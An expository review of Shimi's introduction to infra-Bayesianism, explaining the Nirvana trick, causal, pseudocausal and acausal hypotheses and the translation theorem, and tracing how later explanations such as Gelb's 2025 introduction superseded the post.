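Suppose Nirvana is worth no more than the best ordinary outcome in transparent Newcomb, which is $101. Against the agent that takes one box if it is full and both if it is empty, Murphy can now hard-code the policy "always take both". The agent's expected payoff is then 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $101 = $2.00, so far below $99.01 that Murphy accepts the small chance of Nirvana. Always taking both also guarantees $2.00, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer the better policy. Diffractor found a milder version of this problem in the hitchhiker example, where giving Nirvana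 a utility of 1 lowers the utility that paying guarantees to 0.01. Refusing guarantees 0.005, so the hitchhiker still pays.

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* therefore restricts the second version to predictions about situations that are neither very improbable nor far in the future. The post itself uses infinite reward because this covers more problems. This choice requires extra mathematical machinery because, for example, a negative measure on Nirvana would have a value of minus infinity. The post describes reward 1 as more elegant and more closely tied to learning theory.

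### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

The sequence distinguishes three kinds of hypothesis by how the world can depend on the agent's policy. Shimi writes that he only understood the Nirvana trick correctly after he grasped causality.

A causal hypothesis corresponds to a set of ordinary environments. Every a-measure it returns for one policy must belong to an environment that it also allows for every other policy. As Shimi explains, filling in more of a policy can then divide the probability of an earlier event among its continuations, but cannot change that probability. Transparent Newcomb fails this test without Nirvana, because the box is full 99% of the time for an agent that would take one box and 1% for an agent that would take both, before either has acted. Adding Nirvana makes it pass, because the hypothesis then also allows the second agent to find the box full 99% of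 the time, provided that taking both sends it to Nirvana.

A pseudocausal hypothesis does not use Nirvana and meets a weaker condition. If Θ(π) is the set of a-measures for policy π, the condition is:

If (m, b) is in Θ(π), and every outcome to which m gives weight could also occur under π′, then (m, b) is in Θ(π′).

If two policies differ only in situations that never arise under m, nothing in that world can reveal the difference, so either both policies should allow m or neither should. Shimi explains this correctly, but he reverses the inclusion when he states the condition. He applies it to policies whose outcomes all have weight under m, and on that reading even a perfect predictor would satisfy the condition.

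An acausal hypothesis does not use Nirvana either, and only has to meet the general conditions on belief functions. It can describe problems where the pseudocausal condition fails.

Shimi was at first most confused about why transparent Newcomb with an imperfect predictor satisfies this condition, even though the contents of the box clearly depend on the policy. It does because the box has some chance of being full and some chance of being empty. Any two different policies therefore differ in a situation that can arise, so the condition never requires them to share an a-measure.

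If Omega never makes a mistake, an agent that always takes both boxes is certain to find the transparent box empty and leave with $1. An agent that takes only the transparent box if it is full, and both boxes if it is empty, would do the same thing on seeing an empty box, so the pseudocausal condition requires this outcome to be in the set for the second policy too. But under that policy the box is certain to be full, so the outcome is not in the set and the condition fails.

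Shimi uses the same two policies but swaps their outcomes. He writes that the box is empty for the agent that would take one box on seeing it full, and that Omega always fills it for the agent that always takes both. This reverses Omega's rule, and *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* assigns the sets correctly. Shimi's conclusion is still correct because the argument needs only two policies that act the same on seeing an empty box, where one always finds it empty and the other never does, regardless of which is which.

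The same example shows why the Nirvana trick fails with a perfect predictor. If Murphy hard-codes "always take both", the box is certain to be empty. An agent that would take only one box on seeing it full never sees it full, so it can't prove the prediction wrong and gets $1. Always taking both also guarantees $1, so the two policies tie under maximin.

Shimi's informal summary is that the world depends on the policy imperfectly in the pseudocausal case and exactly in the acausal case. This fits transparent Newcomb, but perfect prediction does not always make a problem acausal. In counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a fair coin and asks for $10 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays $100 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. This is pseudocausal even if Omega is perfect, because the coin has a 50% chance of landing tails and exposing a false prediction. The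 distinction depends on whether a false prediction can keep the agent out of the situation where the agent could disprove it. A driver who predicts perfectly can do this by leaving the hitchhiker in the desert, where he cannot show that he would have paid.

### What the translation theorem allows

Shimi thinks Theorem 3.1 is perhaps one of the most philosophically important results of infra-Bayesianism. Adding Nirvana turns a pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one, and removing it does the reverse. The worst cases stay the same because Murphy avoids Nirvana. People who find policy-dependent worlds confusing can therefore translate those worlds into sets of ordinary environments.

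Shimi's informal version of the theorem, that with Nirvana "everything is policy-independent and causal again", leaves out some limits. The theorem covers hypotheses defined on policies that stop after a finite time, although another theorem in the sequence extends the result to complete policies. Adding Nirvana to a pseudocausal hypothesis and then removing it always restores the original. Removing Nirvana from a causal hypothesis and then adding it back is guaranteed to restore the original only if Nirvana is worth reward 1 forever. If Nirvana's reward is infinite, an agent combining several causal hypotheses into a prior also has to remove Nirvana first and add it back afterwards.

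The theorem does not cover acausal hypotheses. Shimi mentions that a similar result connects them to "surcausal" hypotheses but leaves out the details. The difficulty is that an agent that would take one box has an infinite expected reward against the false prediction "always take both" as long as Omega's error rate is positive, but its reward drops to $1 when the rate reaches 0. Surcausal hypotheses prevent this drop by marking some events as possible even though their probability is 0. If Nirvana is one of these events, Murphy still avoids it.

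An agent can also use an acausal hypothesis without translating it. Theorem 6 in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* covers any set of policy-dependent environments in which changes to the policy in the distant future have uniformly little effect on the present. It shows that the best policy under the corresponding acausal hypothesis is the one with the highest worst case across the set. If the set contains only one environment, this is exactly the policy UDT recommends, including in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. The theorem supports the claim in the summary of *Infra-Bayesianism* that the theory "naturally leads to an implementation of UDT".

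All this assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis about the predictor. For this reason, *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls its analysis of these problems "cheating, in a sense" and says that a much more interesting question is whether an agent could learn the hypothesis by facing a problem repeatedly. The agent must also know what it would have done in every situation that did not arise, and real agents don't know this.

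### From a hack to a consequence

Diffractor later reviewed the introduction and wrote that the Nirvana trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that "pops straight out when you make all the math as elegant as possible". Diffractor had shown this in a post, written after the introduction, on the different forms a hypothesis can take.

The derivation starts from a hypothesis about complete histories of the world, including the agent's own actions. To find out what happens if the agent takes a certain action, one updates on the agent taking it. If the history contains a different action, nothing is left after the update. The worst case is an infimum, and the infimum of an empty set is infinity by convention, so a contradiction has infinite value. If utilities have to lie between 0 and 1, its value is 1. The two versions of Nirvana therefore come from two choices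 of utility range. The earlier post combined infinite Nirvana with utilities between 0 and 1, and Diffractor later blamed this mismatch for much of its complexity.

*Proofs Theorems 6 8 Propositions 2 3*, which accompanies the later post, expresses the trick as a rule for moving from one state to the next. A state is a predicted history that begins with an action and an observation. If the agent takes the predicted action, it can receive the observation and continue with the rest of the history. If it takes any other action, it goes to Nirvana and stays there. The rule also allows Nirvana after a correct prediction, but Murphy never chooses that outcome.

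This explains the pseudocausal case more clearly than Shimi's "imperfect" dependence does. The agent influences the world by making bad histories inconsistent with its actions, so Murphy cannot choose them. In the acausal case, something in the world responds to the policy itself, and the agent may never get to take the action that would contradict a false prediction. The later post translates such problems into pseudocausal form only approximately. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* revisits the opaque, transparent and noisy versions of Newcomb's problem and gives a sufficient condition for an infra-Bayesian agent to approximate the best decision.

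## 2021 to 2026: how readers used the post and what replaced it

Eight months after Shimi's post appeared, Byrnes recommended it in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. He called the sequence the authoritative reference and sent readers who wanted "more pedagogy and context" to Shimi's post or to Daniel Filan's podcast interview with Kosoy. Byrnes was already in touch with Shimi, who had commented on a draft of Byrnes's post. When Byrnes explained why a hypothesis should be a set of distributions, he took his example from the interview, a string of bits with a 0 at every odd position.

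The post also became course reading. Ngo (2022), in *Alignment 201 curriculum*, announced a course for people who had already studied deep learning and reinforcement learning. One of its tracks covers the foundations of agency. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, lists Shimi's post as one of four main readings on its page for that track, *Unit 7*. The others cover agents that are part of their environment, logical induction, and finite factored sets, a mathematical account of causation. The page lists an "Introduction to infra-bayesianism" only as optional reading.

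The unit allows 2 hours and 50 minutes for all four main readings, so readers only have time to read Shimi's post quickly, in one go and for the general idea, which is one of the ways he suggested reading it. BlueDot Impact's *Resources* page lists the post as optional in another of the organisation's courses.

The post has a score of 27 on the Alignment Forum. On LessWrong, a larger discussion site that shares the Forum's posts, it had 58 points in April 2025 and 61 in May 2026. It had no comments on either site. Scores are weak evidence of how readers used the post, because people can vote for a post that looks useful without finishing it, or learn from it and never vote. Filan's interview has only 35 points on LessWrong, although it helped at least one prominent reader more than anything else had.

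The lack of comments means nobody corrected the post's slips publicly beneath it. Shimi thanks Kosoy and Diffractor for answering all his questions and giving feedback, but the post still reverses the pseudocausal condition and swaps the boxes in transparent Newcomb.

### Where readers still got stuck

The interview helped Rohin Shah. Filan had released it on AXRP on 10 March 2021, seven weeks after Shimi's post, and described it as context for the sequence, not a replacement for reading it. The format let Filan interrupt. For example, when Kosoy mentioned that an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself, he asked why not, and she explained the paradox without notation.

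Shah then summarised the sequence in issue 143 of his weekly Alignment Newsletter. He wrote that he had "finally understood" it well enough to do so "thanks to AXRP Episode 5". The issue does not mention Shimi's post, but Shah may never have read it, so this is stronger evidence that the interview was useful than that the post was not.

Shah's summary covers much of the same material as Shimi's post, but adds an interpretation of the unscaled measures. Shah suggests that if a measure has a total weight of 0.01 after an update, that number represents how much the agent cares about the hypothesis, rather than how likely it is. He said he did not yet understand the theory that well and still had doubts about worst-case reasoning.

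Shah also wrote that the theory's contribution was a decision procedure for Knightian uncertainty. Kosoy replied that the decision theory literature already used Knightian uncertainty. She thought the new part was combining it with reinforcement learning theory, including what an agent can learn and how much it loses while learning, and applying the result to questions such as Newcomb's problem. Shimi explains the Newcomb part at length but leaves out the learning theory.

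The update rule also remained difficult. In *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (2022), Jan Kirchner tried to explain it with pictures and high-school mathematics. Kirchner had read the sequence's three-part motivation for the rule at least twice and did not understand even the first part.

In Kirchner's example, someone is looking for a phone in a dark room. They have two bell-shaped distributions for its location, one for each end of the room, and no probabilities for which is right. Then a red light blinks at one end. Kirchner calculates the update twice, giving the outcomes that the light makes unlikely a utility of 0 and then a utility of 1. The second calculation has an extra term, which is larger for the distribution that predicted the light badly. Kirchner concludes that the agent never discards this distribution and will go back to it at the slightest sign that something is wrong.

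This reverses the effect. The extra term, off-history utility, raises a distribution's score, and Murphy picks the distribution with the lowest score. Suppose one distribution gave the light a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.01. If the other outcomes are worth 1, the off-history utilities are 0.5 and 0.99. If the agent now expects utility u under either distribution, the scores are 0.5 + 0.5u and 0.99 + 0.01u. The first is lower for every u below 1, so Murphy ignores the distribution that predicted badly. Murphy picks that distribution in the first case, where the scores are 0.5u and 0.01u.

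Shimi's post might not have prevented this mistake, since it gives the reason for off-history utility but does not include a numerical example of an update. Kirchner ended by wishing for "a better grasp of that Nirvana trick" and referred readers to three unnamed explanations that go further.

### More attempts to explain the theory

By March 2022, people clearly wanted explanations of infra-Bayesianism. That month, someone posted a job advertisement on LessWrong titled "Help Communicate Infrabayesianism". It has 130 points, compared with 111 for the introduction to the infra-Bayesianism sequence, according to the site's *Infra-Bayesianism* page.

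Thomas Larsen's *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* followed in May 2022. It compares an infra-Bayesian agent with a Bayesian one that uses causal decision theory, the view that an agent should consider only what its action will cause. One reader asked why a Bayesian could not adopt UDT instead, and whether infra-Bayesianism ever leads to better beliefs, leaving decisions aside.

The same questions apply to Shimi's post, whose longest example ends with the policy that UDT recommends. Larsen's reader got the reply that the main advantage concerns realizability. That answer is sound, but it needs an example of a Bayesian whose beliefs go wrong, and Shimi does not give one. Such an example appeared only in 2025, with the forecaster who never settles on a prediction for heads and tails that come in blocks that double in length.

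A reader who was putting together a curriculum asked under the sequence's introduction for a more polished account of the theory. Diffractor, who was working on a "living textbook", recommended a set of exercises that would let people reinvent much of the theory themselves. Diffractor thought working through problems gives better feedback and is easier to remember than "slogging through the old posts". But the exercises contain little motivation or philosophy, and Diffractor had trouble judging their difficulty because few people had worked through all of them. The first part came out as "Infra-Exercises" in September 2022. Three weeks later, a video series for beginners appeared on LessWrong, where it has 140 points, the most of any introduction to the theory.

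In 2023, Kosoy wrote in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that most of the written work in her research programme was technical, which "leaves people confused about the motivation". She had to explain the motivation repeatedly in private, and people often confused the whole programme with infra-Bayesianism. Shimi had addressed part of this problem two years earlier by starting the post with the three assumptions behind Kosoy's programme.

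Other writers tried different approaches that year. John Wentworth, who writes on LessWrong as johnswentworth, offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory, where a worst case chosen by an adversary is a familiar idea. Matolcsi wrote "A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism" for people who did not want to learn the mathematics. In August, Lorxus posted a "redistillation" of about 12,000 words, described in its title as having "lots of math". "An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism", by CarolusRenniusVitellius, followed in September, but none of these became the standard introduction.

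In October 2024, Kosoy posted *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda*, recordings of her lectures to students on a research training programme. They cover the wider agenda that includes infra-Bayesianism, and she apologised for the sound quality. In January 2025, Gergely and Kōshin, in *Learning Theory Online Course*, announced six weeks of classes, at four hours a week, for people with the mathematical ability of a university mathematics student. The classes covered only the first part of a sequence of topics that would lead from classical learning theory to infra-Bayesianism.

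Kosoy meant the lectures to complement her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, which does not include Shimi's post. The list is for people who want to understand the research or contribute to it, and much of it is textbooks. For instance, it recommends four chapters of a book on functional analysis, a subject Shimi had pieced together from Wikipedia. Kosoy called the list flawed, said she had not read everything on it from cover to cover, and invited suggestions of better sources, so the omission does not mean she judged the post to be bad.

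### Gelb's introduction

Diffractor and Kosoy now recommend *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) by Brittany Gelb. In a note added to their first post, they warn newcomers that the sequence "uses obsolete notation and is not optimized for pedagogy", although it contains some results not available elsewhere. Shimi wrote his post as a guide to that sequence, so the note weakens the main reason for reading it.

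Gelb and Shimi both start from the problem of a learner whose hypotheses do not include the truth. Shimi explains it mainly through earlier research, while Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows a Bayesian failing. Gelb's post contains the doubling blocks and a thought experiment about "Dutch-booking" Bayesians, which means getting them to accept a combination of bets that is certain to lose money.

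Gelb then teaches ordinary reinforcement learning theory before introducing infra-Bayesianism. The central idea is regret, the difference between what a policy earns and what the agent could have earned if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. A set of hypotheses is learnable if some policy's average regret shrinks towards zero under each of them as the agent looks further ahead.

For example, suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of 1,000 steps. One button always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the agent has two hypotheses about which is which. It can try one button and switch if it gets 0. It then loses at most 1 in total, or 0.001 per step. The average loss falls toward 0 as the number of steps grows, so the two hypotheses are learnable.

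Now suppose pressing the wrong button even once ends all reward forever. Whichever button the agent tries first, its regret is 1 per step under one of the hypotheses, no matter how long it continues. Learning theorists call such an irreversible mistake a trap, and here it makes the hypotheses unlearnable.

Gelb's third part extends these ideas to hypotheses that are sets of distributions. Regret becomes the highest worst-case utility any policy could achieve under the hypothesis, minus the worst-case utility of the agent's policy. Kosoy's defence of worst-case reasoning relies on this extension, because the guarantee she described to Shah holds only for a learnable class of hypotheses. Shimi writes that the aim is to derive guarantees about the policy an agent learns, but he never explains what learning a policy would mean.

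Gelb also uses simpler mathematical objects called credal sets, which are closed convex sets of ordinary probability distributions, so readers do not need negative measures or off-history utility. Credal sets are enough for learnability because it concerns whole policies, which one can compare before the agent has observed anything. An agent that reconsiders its plan along the way needs more than credal sets. In the coin example, after heads and rescaling, COPY has an off-history utility of 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS has none. A set of probability distributions cannot record that difference, so explaining how an agent updates consistently still requires Shimi's more complicated objects.

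Predictors have a much smaller role at the start of Gelb's introduction than in Shimi's post. Shimi uses the hitchhiker to explain updating and devotes the last part of his post to problems involving predictors. Gelb covered learnability and decision processes first, then took up these problems in December 2025 in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*. "Fuzzy" hypotheses are more general than credal sets, so a reader who wants to understand predictors eventually has to go beyond credal sets.

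Gelb's five main posts of 2025 have a total estimated reading time of 79 minutes on LessWrong, not counting separate posts with proofs, compared with 24 minutes for Shimi's post. As of 26 May 2026, the site's page on infra-Bayesianism listed no introduction newer than Gelb's.

### Reading the post today

The first part of Shimi's post needs the least correction, because the problem of non-realizability has not changed and neither have the three assumptions that make Kosoy's approach to it worthwhile. But the survey of research is out of date. Shimi had already left out *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*, a post on advanced results that Diffractor published while he was finishing his own. Kosoy has since worked on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents, including in a 2024 paper on bandits, which are problems of choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Shimi quotes her 2020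 remark that reinforcement learning has few results without realizability, but she made it before this work.

In the second part, the case for off-history utility and the definition of an infradistribution are still sound, apart from the slips about sa-measures and upper-completeness. But the terms differ from those in Gelb's introduction:

| Shimi's post | Gelb's introduction |
|---|---|
| Utility, with the agent maximising its lowest expected value | Loss, with the agent minimising its highest expected value |
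| Closed convex set of probability distributions | Credal set |
| Belief function, which returns a set of a-measures for each policy | Law, which returns a credal set for each policy |
| Infinite history | Destiny |

Switching from utility to loss does not change the agent's decisions. If loss is 1 minus utility, the lowest expected utility becomes the highest expected loss. In the coin example, the worst-case losses are 0.5 for always saying "tails" and 0.75, 0.75 and 1 for the other policies, so the agent still always says "tails". Translating belief functions takes more care, since a credal set cannot represent everything that a set of a-measures can.

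The third part of Shimi's post has dated most. It follows *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, which Diffractor later said had not held up nearly as well as *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, the post behind Shimi's account of infradistributions. Shimi's explanation of why Murphy avoids Nirvana is still useful, provided Nirvana is worth infinite reward. The original post is the better source for the exact conditions on pseudocausal hypotheses, and Diffractor's later derivation from contradictory histories is the better source for why the Nirvana trick works.
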